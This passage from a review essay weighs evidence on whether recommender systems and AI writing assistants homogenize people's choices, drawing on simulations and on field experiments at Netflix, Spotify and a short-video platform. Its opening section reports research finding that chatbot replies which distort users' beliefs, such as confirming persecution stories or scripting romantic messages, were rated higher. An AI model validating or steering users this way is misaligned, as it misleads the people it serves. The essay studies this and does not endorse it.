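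### Evidence from systems in use

Real ratings do seem to create an incentive to influence people in ways they might regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as the chatbot confirming a persecution story or scripting someone's romantic messages. Distorted beliefs were the most common kind, with severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

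In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the moderate and severe cases received a thumbs-up more often than average. A model trained to predict human preferences and favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the more troubling response higher. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present in the feedback. But people who want validation may ask for it and then rate it highly, so high ratings don't show that Claude changed what they wanted, or that training had taught it to try.

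The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe problems also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues say the cause is uncertain, because the people who submit ratings may have changed over that period.

Recommender engineers are adopting the longer horizons that raised concerns in the simulations. *RecoMind* (2025) describes how to move a very large recommender from supervised learning to reinforcement learning that optimizes a whole session (one continuous visit). It argues that ignoring longer-term engagement can lead to repetitive and narrow recommendations, so a longer horizon might also broaden what people see. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), a recommender trained on the total value of a session beat supervised ones on estimates of long-term utility. Such a gain could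 come from choosing better items or from changing the user during the visit.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a deployed recommender acts on the incentive to make its users easier to predict. Training on single sessions would capture only part of that incentive, because it rewards a recommender for putting someone in the mood for more videos that evening but not for changing what they want to watch next month.

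## Recommendation feedback loops in simulation

A feedback loop can narrow what people choose even if the recommender gains nothing, as in the earlier example of boxing videos. Retraining can drive such a loop, because each new version learns from choices that the previous version influenced.

Suppose a music service offers a listener one new jazz album and one new pop album every day. On a scale from 0 to 1, her enjoyment would be 0.6 for the jazz and 0.4 for the pop. The album in second place gets 57 percent as much attention as the one at the top, and she plays the album with the higher product of enjoyment and attention. If the pop album is on top, it scores 0.4 and the jazz album scores 0.34, so she plays the pop. The service records this and puts pop on top again the next day. If jazz had been on top on the first day, she would have played jazz every day.

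Her tastes are the same in both cases, and a click predictor would soon be right every day in both. The service therefore gains nothing when she settles on pop, but she loses a third of her enjoyment.

### Measuring likeness and concentration

Researchers usually measure homogenization with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two users have both chosen divided by the number at least one of them has chosen. If one user has played songs A, B, C and D and another has played C, D, E and F, they share two of the six songs, so the index is 0.33. The index is 0 for users with no items in common and 1 for users with identical sets.

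The usual measure of concentration is the Gini coefficient. If n items have been chosen w₁ to wₙ times, with an average of w̄, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2n²w̄).

Four songs with 10 plays each have a Gini coefficient of 0. If the same 40 plays are split 20, 10, 5 and 5, the coefficient is 0.31, and if one song gets all of them, it is 0.75. The maximum approaches 1 as the catalogue grows.

### Retraining with fixed tastes

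The attention rule in the music example comes from *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017). They simulated 100 users whose tastes never change. At each step, ten new items appear and each user picks one item they haven't picked before. On average, users know 98 percent of an item's value to them in advance, so recommendations influence their choices almost entirely by moving items up or down the list.

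They compared six recommenders and averaged the results over ten random seeds:

- Popularity ranks items by how many people have chosen them.
- Content filtering matches the attributes of items to a user's past choices.
- Matrix factorization describes each user and item with a few numbers learned from the record of who chose what.
- Social filtering relies on the choices of a user's friends.
- The random recommender puts items in random order.
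- The ideal recommender ranks items by their true value to the user.

In one version of the experiment, Chaney and colleagues trained each recommender once, halfway through 100 steps. In the other, they retrained it at every step after the first ten. They then paired each user with the person whom the recommender represented as most similar and calculated the Jaccard index of the pair's choices. Because people with similar tastes should end up with some of the same items, they subtracted the index the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations.

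When recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference then faded. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than ideal recommendations did. This difference kept growing, without a matching gain in the value users got from their choices. Users who got less value also tended to be more homogenized.

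Retraining may not explain the whole contrast. A recommender trained once can suggest only items from the first half of the run, and its best suggestions run out because no user picks an item twice. That could also make the homogenization fade.

The simulation assumes that users' tastes are fixed, but someone who saw only the click logs might conclude that those tastes had converged. The logs would also be a biased test for a new recommender. Chaney and colleagues point out that systems score better on such data when they resemble the one that shaped it.

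### A result that depends on one line of code

In *T-RECS*, a paper about a software package for such simulations, Lucherini, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the experiment from its published description and ran 400 trials for each recommender. Their results were similar to the original ones, with much more homogenization under repeated training.

In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), members of the same team, showed how much the results depend on how users are paired. Early in the replication, they had paired users by their true tastes instead of by the recommender's representation of them, a difference of one line of code among hundreds. With that pairing, matrix factorization and content filtering made users less alike than ideal recommendations did.

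For example, suppose Ann and Ben like jazz, while Cat and Dan like folk. An ideal recommender gives Ann and Ben the same jazz albums and Cat and Dan the same folk albums. A poor one gives one list to both Ann and Cat and another to both Ben and Dan.

| Pair | Jaccard index, ideal recommender | Jaccard index, poor recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben (same tastes) | 1 | 0 |
| Ann and Cat (grouped by the poor recommender) | 0 | 1 |
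| Average over all six pairs | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The poor recommender seems to have homogenized people completely when we pair them as it does, but to have driven them apart when we pair them by taste. On average, people are exactly as alike as before, but who resembles whom has changed.

Chaney and colleagues also matched users at random, which avoids the problem. Every recommender except the random one still made users more alike than the ideal recommender did. The popularity ranking had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest. This result is better evidence of general homogenization than the one for paired neighbours.

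### Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from real records instead of invented tastes. After filtering, one dataset covered 1,021 Amazon customers and 1,448 items, such as coffee and electrical outlets, and the other covered 366 users of the music site Last.fm and 9,254 artists. They used six months of each dataset to set up eight recommenders, then simulated two years in 24 monthly cycles, retraining the recommenders after each one.

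The simulation took the number of items each person chose each day from the real data and determined which items. A user picked from the recommender's list of 20 items with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently, according to a model described below. The researchers tried adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

On Amazon, concentration generally increased with adoption. It increased most with the SpectralCF recommender, which uses patterns in the whole network of users and items. Its Gini coefficient for all purchases rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. The average Jaccard index over all pairs of users more than doubled for SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2. On Last.fm, the index rose by at most about 15 percent, and it fell slightly for ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen.

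Much of the Amazon effect may arise without a feedback loop. In the initial tests, before any simulated choices, SpectralCF's recommendations covered only 1.7 percent of the Amazon catalogue, or about 25 items. DCN-V2 covered 4.1 percent and BPR 7.5 percent, while each of the other five recommenders covered at least 39 percent. The three with the lowest coverage also made users most alike. On Last.fm, DCN-V2 had the lowest coverage and produced the largest rise in similarity.

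If everyone chose equally often among the same 25 of the 1,448 items, the Gini coefficient would be 0.98 even without retraining. A run at full adoption without retraining would separate the effect of short lists from that of the feedback loop, but Barlacchi and colleagues don't report one.

### The diversity paradox

Some studies have found that recommenders make each person's consumption more diverse while making the platform's total consumption less diverse. Researchers call this the diversity paradox, although both changes can happen at once. Suppose four people each buy a different item, and a recommender then leads all four to split their purchases equally between the same two items. Each person now buys two different items instead of one, but the platform as a whole sells two instead of four.

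*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, found this pattern on Amazon data for most of the recommenders it tested. As adoption rose, individuals spread their purchases more evenly, and their average Gini coefficient fell by 11 to 35 percent. Collective diversity fell by up to 28 percent, with the largest fall under LightGCN, which recommended only the 20 most popular items and raised user similarity by 110 percent. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender, lowered similarity by up to 33 percent, so a recommender could be accurate without making users more alike.

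In the 2026 paper, Barlacchi and colleagues argue that the gain in individual diversity is "illusory". The gain appears when they compare different adoption rates at the end of a run, but when they hold the adoption rate fixed and follow users over time, individual diversity falls steadily on both platforms. They attribute this decline to the feedback loop.

However, they report the fall at every adoption rate, including zero, which the 2025 paper describes as users choosing without any influence from the recommender. The recommender therefore can't be the whole cause of the fall.

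Another possible explanation is the choice model that the simulation assumes. When users choose independently, 40 percent of the items they consider are the platform's most popular, 40 percent are their own most frequent past choices, and 20 percent are unfamiliar. The model also makes popular items more attractive to users whose past choices are more unevenly spread. Repeating a few popular choices makes a user's record more uneven, which makes popular items more attractive to that user, so the model contains a feedback loop even without a recommender.

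The measure itself may add to the trend. The individual Gini coefficient covers only items that the user has chosen at least once, and it counts every choice in the user's history. In the earlier example, a person picks among four items with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. After two choices, they have picked either one item twice or two items once each, and the coefficient is 0 in both cases. Over many choices it approaches 0.31, so the person seems to be losing diversity even though their habits, and therefore their entropy, have not changed.

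We have to compare adoption rates at the same point in time to see what the recommender contributes. On Last.fm, users who relied more on recommendations had much more evenly spread listening after the two years than those who chose independently. On Amazon, the difference was small and depended on the recommender. Individual diversity can fall over time in every condition and still be higher with the recommender than without it, so the word "illusory" seems too strong.

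But listening can become more even without users exploring new artists. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, the number of listeners per artist hardly changed, and Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that users were dividing their time differently among artists they already knew.

### Narrowing that starts with the user

People can also narrow their choices because of what they learn from earlier ones. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar simulated users who are unsure how much they will like an item until they try it, and who then draw conclusions about similar items. For example, someone who enjoys the film *John Wick* will expect to enjoy the sequel.

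In their example, four items form a circle. A user expects a value of 0 from each, with a variance of 1, then tries one and finds it is worth 0.5. The user now expects 0.25 from its two neighbours and 0.125 from the item opposite. The variance drops to 0.75 for the neighbours but only to 0.94 for the opposite item, so a neighbour seems both better and safer.

If the first item is worth −0.5 instead, its neighbours look worse than the opposite item. A user who doesn't mind risk then picks the opposite item, while a sufficiently cautious one picks a neighbour because its value is less uncertain.

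Aridor and colleagues ran 100 populations of 100 users for each combination of settings, with each user choosing 20 items out of 200. Without a recommender, each user's successive choices became increasingly similar. A recommender that showed users how much people in general valued each item reduced this narrowing, but it also raised the average Jaccard index between users because everyone received the same information about which items were good. This is another version of the diversity paradox, caused by shared information instead of position in a list. When the values of similar items were unrelated, users did not narrow their choices.

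Among users who didn't mind risk and had no recommender, those with the least varied choices tended to get the most value, so narrowing was not a sign that users were doing badly. Users who find a good item early have a reason to stay near it, while those who keep being disappointed move around.

Content creators can also narrow what they offer. Lucherini and colleagues extended their replication by letting creators shift their output towards whatever users had just chosen. The entropy of each creator's output fell with every recommender, including the random one. A Jaccard index can fail to show how this affects users. If two creators with separate, loyal audiences start making similar things, their audiences will consume much the same material but still have no items in common.

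### When recommendations change tastes

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) drops the assumption that tastes are fixed. In its model, each recommendation shifts the user's tastes towards the recommended item, by an amount that shrinks over time. The recommender is a bandit algorithm that treats tastes as constant. A parameter *a* determines how strongly it favours items it predicts the user will like, and when *a* is 0 it recommends at random.

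The simplest case has two items, folk at −1 and jazz at +1, with the user's taste x somewhere between them. If the recommender has estimated x correctly, its average recommendation is tanh(ax), a curve that rises from −1 to 1. Tastes stop moving when they match what the recommender offers:

x = tanh(ax).

If a is 1 or less, the only solution is 0, so every user ends up liking folk and jazz equally. If a is 1.5, there are also solutions at about 0.86 and −0.86. A user who starts with a slight preference for jazz will typically drift to 0.86 and get jazz 93 percent of the time, while one with a slight preference for folk drifts the other way. (Zero remains a solution, but any small preference grows.)

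The stronger setting makes users less alike and easier to predict, with the entropy of each user's recommendations falling to 0.37 bits. The weaker setting makes users more alike but leaves that entropy at its maximum of 1 bit.

Lankireddy and colleagues show that a similar pattern holds with many items. When a is small, all users end up with the same tastes wherever they started. When a is large, there can be several end points, close to the items that the recommender promotes most strongly. In one of their examples, raising a from 7 to 8 changes a single end point into several. At every end point, the recommender's estimate matches the user's tastes, so its accuracy cannot be used to detect that those tastes have changed.

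The analysis assumes that recommendations pull people's tastes towards what is recommended. Oddly, this implies that someone who received random recommendations for long enough would come to prefer the average of the catalogue, whatever they had liked before. The analysis shows how the recommender's settings would matter if recommendations pulled tastes in this way, but gives no evidence that they do.

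### What a simulation can establish

Winecoff and colleagues compare such simulations to laboratory experiments. Their example is Thomas Schelling's work on segregation, which showed that a simple preference about neighbours is enough to divide a population into separate districts. Schelling could show that this one mechanism was sufficient with a model that did not resemble a real city.

The simulation by Chaney and colleagues similarly supports the conclusion that if people pay more attention to the top of a list, retraining can make their choices more alike while their tastes stay the same. The size of this effect on a real platform depends on how people choose there. Winecoff and colleagues describe a physical model of San Francisco Bay, built by the US Army Corps of Engineers in the 1950s. Engineers could use it to answer a practical question about a proposed dam because they had calibrated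 its water flows against measurements from the bay. To estimate effects on a real platform, a recommender simulation would need comparable measurements of people's choices.

The choice of model can even reverse the conclusion about whether recommendations narrow what individuals try. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users know almost everything about the items, so a recommender mainly changes what they notice. In Aridor and colleagues' simulation, users know little, so a recommender informs them and broadens what they try. Yet recommendations make users more alike in both simulations. Homogenization is therefore a better-supported prediction than individual narrowing, although the NeuMF results show that it is not inevitable.

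*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as simulated shoppers to try to make their choices more realistic. The researchers simulated 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys and games, giving each a profile based on a real purchase history. In each of 15 cycles, every shopper picked one recommended item, and the researchers then retrained the recommenders.

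One simulation study compared two conventional recommenders with two generative ones, which represent each item as a sequence of codes and recommend items by generating codes. The generative recommenders generally kept showing each shopper a wider range of items and were slower to make shoppers alike. The codes they generated still became more concentrated over time, though less so in larger models.

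Shoppers in this simulation always choose from the recommended list (equivalent to an adoption rate of 1). The simulation can therefore be used to rank recommenders, but not to show what people would have chosen without one. Yang and colleagues also did not calibrate the shoppers against real responses to recommendations. Tendencies in the underlying language model could make thousands of simulated shoppers alike in ways that real customers are not. Randomized experiments on real platforms avoid this problem.

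## What field experiments on real platforms show

Netflix periodically keeps a small, randomly chosen share of its subscribers on an old version of its recommender while everyone else receives updates. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the updates. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports on one of these holdback experiments, which ran for 60 days between February and April 2025 and included 8,559,252 subscribers.

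About 80 percent of viewing on Netflix comes from recommendations, so updates to the recommender can affect much of what people watch. During the experiment, engineers changed the structure of the ranking model, the features it uses, and the weight that training gives to actions such as plays and thumbs-up ratings. They also added specialized rankers for some parts of the app. They did not design any of these updates to favour titles at any particular level of popularity.

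### Less concentrated viewing at Netflix

Aridor and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = Σ sⱼ²,

where sⱼ is title j's share of all plays. If four titles each get a quarter of the plays, the index is 0.25. If their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, it is 0.34. The index is the chance that two plays picked at random are of the same title. Its inverse is the number of equally popular titles that would give the same concentration, which is 4 in the first case and 2.9 in the second. Unlike the Gini coefficient, HHI does not change when a service adds titles that nobody watches. It depends mostly on the biggest hits.

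| Outcome | Change with the updated recommender |
|---|---|
| HHI of recommendations | −5.7% |
| HHI of plays | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Distinct titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

The updates spread plays slightly more evenly across titles, equivalent to going from 100 equally popular titles to about 101. Recommendations and plays moved away from the top 5 percent of titles and towards moderately popular ones, which Aridor and colleagues define as the rest of the more popular half. The less popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing.

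These effects are small, but they come from two months of routine engineering. Aridor and colleagues estimate that the rise in viewing days was about a twentieth of what Netflix would lose if it returned to the type of algorithm it used ten years earlier.

People also finished more titles and gave more positive ratings in total. However, the share of titles that they watched for at least 30 minutes (or to the end, if shorter) fell slightly, and so did the share that they rated positively. The updates led people to try more titles, and people in both groups tended to like the first titles they tried more than later ones, so both shares could have fallen even if the recommendations did not get worse.

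### Why better recommendations spread viewing

Aridor and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each user has one best title, which may be a hit, a moderately popular title or a niche one. The recommender suggests that title when it can identify it. Otherwise it recommends the hit, because popular titles generate more data and are a safer guess.

Suppose a hit is the best title for 50 percent of users, a moderately popular title is best for 35 percent, and a niche title is best for 15 percent. The recommender identifies 60 percent of the users who would prefer the moderately popular title and 20 percent of those who would prefer the niche one, and it shows everyone else the hit. The moderately popular title then goes to 21 percent of all users, the niche title to 3 percent and the hit to 76 percent. If better inference raises the two identification rates to 70 and 22 percent,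 the moderately popular title goes to 24.5 percent, the niche title to 3.3 percent and the hit to 72.2 percent. Total viewing also rises, because some of the newly identified users would have watched nothing if they had been shown only the hit.

The model assumes that improvements help moderately popular titles most. Aridor and colleagues argue that Netflix already matches hits to their audiences reliably, while niche titles have too little data and too few potential viewers. In a more detailed version of the model, the pattern holds only for recommenders of intermediate quality. The experiment's results are consistent with this account, but the experiment does not test it against others.

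In the model, users' tastes are fixed and the recommender gets better at finding them. On this account, the updates improved Netflix's score by helping the recommender learn users' tastes rather than by steering users.

### What the Netflix experiment leaves open

All six authors worked at Netflix during the project. Their experiment also compares two mature recommenders, so it cannot show what people would watch without one. Many subscribers in both groups had presumably used earlier versions for years, so any lasting effect on their tastes would not appear as a difference between the groups.

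A more basic limitation is that HHI describes all users together, so it can fall even when each person's choices become more predictable. Suppose four people each choose at random between the same two films. The index is 0.5, and each person's choice has an entropy of 1 bit. If each person then settles on a different film, the index falls to 0.25 and each person's choice becomes perfectly predictable.

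The number of distinct titles is better evidence about individuals. It rose about twice as much as the number of plays, so people were not just watching more episodes of the same series. But they may still have watched more titles of the same kind, such as one dating show after another, and become easier to predict.

Netflix built the new recommender from updates it had A/B tested separately. Hardt and colleagues pointed out that such testing can favour versions that make users more predictable. Two months of these updates led people to watch slightly more titles. This is some evidence against rapid narrowing, but we can infer little from it about slow changes over many years.

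### Netflix with a simpler recommender

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one. They fitted a model of choice to the viewing of about 2 million US users over 35 days in early 2025, then simulated the alternatives rather than testing them on subscribers. In the model, a title's appeal depends on the user's viewing history, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it.

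A five-week experiment tested the model on eight groups of about a million Netflix users each. Netflix promoted some kinds of title at the expense of others, and the model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did.

| Replacement for the current recommender | Engagement | Gini coefficient | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −0.7% | −2.5% |
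| Most popular titles | −12% | −0.1% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +1.1% | +37.5% |

Engagement here is the probability that a user watches something on a given day. If current viewing is as concentrated as it would be if spread evenly across 100 titles, the equivalent number of titles would be about 103 with random recommendations, 73 with matrix factorization and 70 with a popularity ranking. The current system therefore reduces variety only slightly compared with random recommendations, while the two older methods would concentrate viewing far more.

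This helps reconcile the Netflix results with simulations in which recommenders concentrate consumption. Chaney and colleagues simulated matrix factorization and popularity rankings, among other methods, and both also concentrate viewing in the Netflix model. But Zielnicki and colleagues used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorization, so the 37.5 percent figure is not an estimate for any system that Netflix ran.

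They also asked why people watch the titles Netflix recommends. Someone who receives a recommendation is far more likely to watch the title than an average user who does not. On average, they attribute 51.3 percent of this gap to the recipient already being more interested in the title, 6.8 percent to the effect the recommendation would have on anyone, and 41.9 percent to the recommendation having a larger effect on the people Netflix chose.

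Treating the whole gap in viewing logs as the recommender's influence would therefore overstate that influence by about a factor of two. The split between the last two parts depends heavily on the model, which gives every user the same bonus for a given title and position on the page. If the bonus triples a small chance of watching, it adds 0.2 percentage points for someone who starts at 0.1 percent and about 2 points for someone who starts at 1 percent. The recommender can get the larger effect by finding people who are already interested, without changing what they like.

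### Podcasts, shopping and news

An earlier experiment at Spotify measured how varied each person's listening was. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, all of them saw a shelf of ten podcasts in the app. For about half, a neural network chose the podcasts based on their music history and demographic information. The others saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

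Personalization increased podcast streams by 28.9 percent. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, it made individual listening less varied, lowering the average entropy of the categories they listened to by 11.5 percent. A measure of the differences between listeners rose by 6 percent. Streams were also spread more evenly across the 1,000 most popular podcasts, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.692 to 0.642.

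The entropy figure comes from comparing somewhat different groups of people, because personalization attracted many listeners who would otherwise have streamed nothing. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, using age, gender and account age to infer which listeners these were. For this group, personalization lowered entropy by an estimated 0.070 nats, or about 0.10 bits.

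Even this result depends on how podcasts are labelled. Someone who streams a single podcast has an entropy of 0 bits if the podcast has one category tag and 1 bit if it has two. The people personalization attracted streamed only about 1.5 podcasts each, so tags could account for much of the difference in the overall comparison. Holtz and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the effect comes from podcasts with fewer tags.

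A large retail experiment gave nearly the opposite result. In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) studied 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products at a major North American retailer. They tested collaborative filters, which make suggestions of the form "customers who bought this item also bought". The filters made total sales less diverse than they were without recommendations, especially when they used purchase records instead of product views. According to Holtz and colleagues, each shopper's purchases in this experiment stayed about as varied as before or became more so.

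| Platform | What the recommender replaced | Each person's range | Total concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify podcasts | Podcasts popular with similar people | Narrower | Lower |
| Retailer | No recommendations | Unchanged or wider | Higher |
| Netflix | An older version of the recommender | Slightly more titles | Lower |

The experiments probably disagree partly because their control groups differed. Spotify's control group saw lists of popular podcasts, which would tend to concentrate listening on the same shows. Compared with that, personalization seems to increase variety across the platform. The retailer's control group had no such lists. The two experiments also used different algorithms and counted different things, which matters because a shopper can buy a wider range of products without buying from more categories.

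Personalization may affect news reading in much the same way as it affects listening on Spotify. Holtz and colleagues describe an experiment on a news site by Claussen and colleagues, who found that personalization narrowed what each person read, even in sections of the site that were not personalized.

### Changed choices and changed preferences

Effects outside the personalized part of a service could mean that preferences have shifted. The Spotify experiment also found such effects. Among people who streamed podcasts from elsewhere in the app, entropy was 3.3 percent lower in the personalized group. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may be able to affect preferences.

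Data from after the experiment do not support a lasting change in what people wanted. Spotify briefly removed the shelf and then gave everyone the personalized version. The differences between the two groups quickly shrank, and some disappeared. If two weeks of personalized recommendations had changed what people wanted, some of the difference should have lasted. Longer exposure might have a different effect.

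Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied much more listening, but without random assignment. Their main dataset covered about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million people in July 2019. They represented each song as a point in space, with songs that often appear in the same playlists close together. A listener is a specialist if their songs lie close together and a generalist if their songs are spread out.

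The vast majority of paying users heard less varied songs on playlists and radio stations chosen for them than when they chose songs themselves. People whose listening became more varied over a year also moved away from algorithmic listening. Both patterns could arise because recommendations narrow people's listening, or because people use recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want something different, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge.

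Breadth of listening was fairly stable. The correlation between a person's scores was 0.72 from one month to the next and 0.56 after a year. A large, rapid change in most listeners is therefore unlikely, although the correlation would not change if everyone's score shifted equally.

*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) compares people's listening before and after they adopt Spotify. Adopters play a larger set of music, which by itself makes any two of them more likely to overlap. After adjusting for this, the paper finds that adoption makes people's listening less alike, and that the effect grows over time and is stronger for heavy users. Listeners seem to move apart, as they do with podcasts.

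Nguyen and colleagues found that people choose increasingly similar items even without recommendations, so choices that narrow over time are not enough to show that a recommender caused the narrowing. Aridor and colleagues built their 2019 simulation of uncertain users to explain this finding.

People may also respond to a recommendation because they learn something from it. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports that, in a field experiment on the film-recommendation site MovieLens, information was a major part of the effect of recommendations. Information can change people's choices without changing their preferences.

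### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

The clearest field evidence of a feedback loop comes from a campaign meant to reduce app use. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied the campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos in spring 2022 that told viewers it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the recommender gave these videos a small boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10 percent of users. The boost stopped for each user after they had received one reminder.

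Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 people from each group. In the boosted group, 18.5 percent received a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the others. The boosted group still used the app 14.75 percent more between 1 and 5 a.m. that week, and 2.18 percent more overall. Its night-time use was still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks later, but the difference in total use had faded by the seventh week.

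The feed also shifted toward games, which rose from 3.92 percent of recommended videos to about 4.07 percent, and the increase continued over the following eight weeks. Anime, sports and celebrity entertainment gained share too, while books, cars and current affairs lost share. The largest gains tended to be in categories that fans of celebrity videos already saw often.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. In their account, the reminders produced new data about these people's tastes, and later updates to the recommender used those data to correct its estimates and change the rest of the feed.

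Users also watched a larger share of the videos they received in almost every category. A better-informed recommender could explain this, but so could a shift in users' tastes toward the feed. The share watched did not rise most in categories related to celebrity content, as it should have if the reminders had worked as advertisements for that content. Luo and colleagues cannot fully rule out that the campaign made people fonder of the platform in general, but they found no increase in live-stream viewing, which a different system handles.

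Some of the researchers' other evidence is weaker. They expected feeds to change most for people who had been receiving a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender had the most left to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. Sleeping habits could also explain part of the change in the feed, because the ranking takes account of the time of day and people who stay up later may see more of the content that is popular at night.

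The experiment shows that a brief change in recommendations can alter users' behaviour and their feeds for weeks, even when the platform's operator wants the opposite. It does not show that users became more predictable. The average user watches about 120 of the 400 videos served each day. If every video had the same 30 percent chance of being watched, a small rise in that chance would make each decision slightly harder to predict, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

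### Russell's claim and the platform data

These experiments support the claim that recommendations can change what people choose and sometimes make those choices less varied. None shows that a recommender made people more predictable by changing what they wanted, as Russell claims social media algorithms have done. But the experiments do not rule out his claim, because most lasted only weeks, their control groups usually had a recommender too, and they measured plays, purchases and ratings, not political views.

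The field experiments also did not measure how well the best available predictor could do for each person. Researchers seem to have given this question little attention. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) describes the work on predictability in recommender systems as "tiny". It cites a study of shoppers whose visits to merchants were harder to predict in the short run than in the long run. That pattern reflects people's habits and would exist without a recommender.

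Russell's complaint that the companies hold the facts is partly justified. Netflix employees wrote both Netflix papers, and Spotify employees co-wrote the papers on both Spotify experiments. The Chinese platform gave Luo and colleagues data but did not tell them how large its boost was.

A search also found no direct test of his premise that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. The nearest evidence concerns music. Anderson and colleagues ran a one-week experiment with 540,000 users of Spotify's free version, who listened to playlists of songs from particular decades. Spotify randomly assigned each user one of three song rankings: by popularity, by similarity to the user's past listening, or by a neural network trained to predict which songs people would finish.

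| Comparison | Listeners | Songs streamed | Songs skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity instead of popularity | Generalists | +10.03% | +4.71% |
| Similarity instead of popularity | Specialists | +25.66% | +2.89% |
| Neural network instead of similarity | Generalists | +1.82% | +0.90% |
| Neural network instead of similarity | Specialists | +1.30% | −9.76% |

Personalization helped far more with specialists. This may be because people with narrow tastes are easier to serve, or because the popularity ranking suited them badly and left more room for improvement. The fall in skips is better evidence that they are easier to serve, because the neural network improved on a ranking that was already personal. The result is about narrow tastes, not extreme political views.

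*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) examines sequences of five YouTube recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Far-left and far-right political actors appeared disproportionately often. Recommendations also tended to match the politics of the videos watched earlier, most strongly after videos from the left, the centre or neutral sources rather than the extremes. This fits poorly with Russell's suggestion that no category of article would reliably attract centrists, although the study measured what YouTube recommended and not what people would have clicked on.

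A company may not profit from narrowing what its users listen to, even if narrow listeners are easier to serve. Among Spotify's most active paying users, specialists were 3 percentage points more likely than the average user to have left a year later, while generalists were 7 points less likely. Among the most active free users, the broadest listeners were 35 points more likely than the narrowest to become subscribers. Anderson and colleagues caution that enthusiasm for music could explain both varied listening and loyalty. If variety itself keeps people subscribed, a recommender trained only on immediate plays could lose the company money by narrowing their listening.

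## AI writing assistants and the narrowing of human expression

A recommender influences which finished works people choose, whereas a writing assistant suggests words for them to use as their own. Developers may train later models on what those people write. If many people accept similar suggestions, their writing could become more alike and easier for those models to predict.

A feedback loop in which AI writing assistants narrow human expression would take four steps. The model has to give different people similar suggestions, people have to adopt them, the text they write has to enter training data, and the next model has to learn from a narrower range of writing. Researchers have tested the first two steps with real models and writers. For the other two, they have mostly relied on theory, simulations and chat logs.

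### How similar the suggestions are

Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", and called this sameness an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6 percent, while the rest used dozens of other images. So one answer dominated rather than two. Of the 12 topics they tried, time produced some of the least varied answers.

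Jiang and colleagues measured similarity with embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They treated a similarity score above 0.8 as convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of answers to the same prompt score above 0.8 even when their ideas differ. The original answers did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Neither team collected answers from people, who may also give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues could also make the models' answers more varied just by changing the prompt.

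### What the training rewards

A language model first learns to predict text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of small open models write stories at each stage. They measured the stories' surprisal, which is how unpredictable the text was to a model from the other family that had not been trained for chat. Post-training lowered surprisal per token (a word or piece of a word) by 7 to 9 percent in one family and by 24 to 25 percent in the other. Nearly all of the drop came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before they learned from rankings of better and worse ones.

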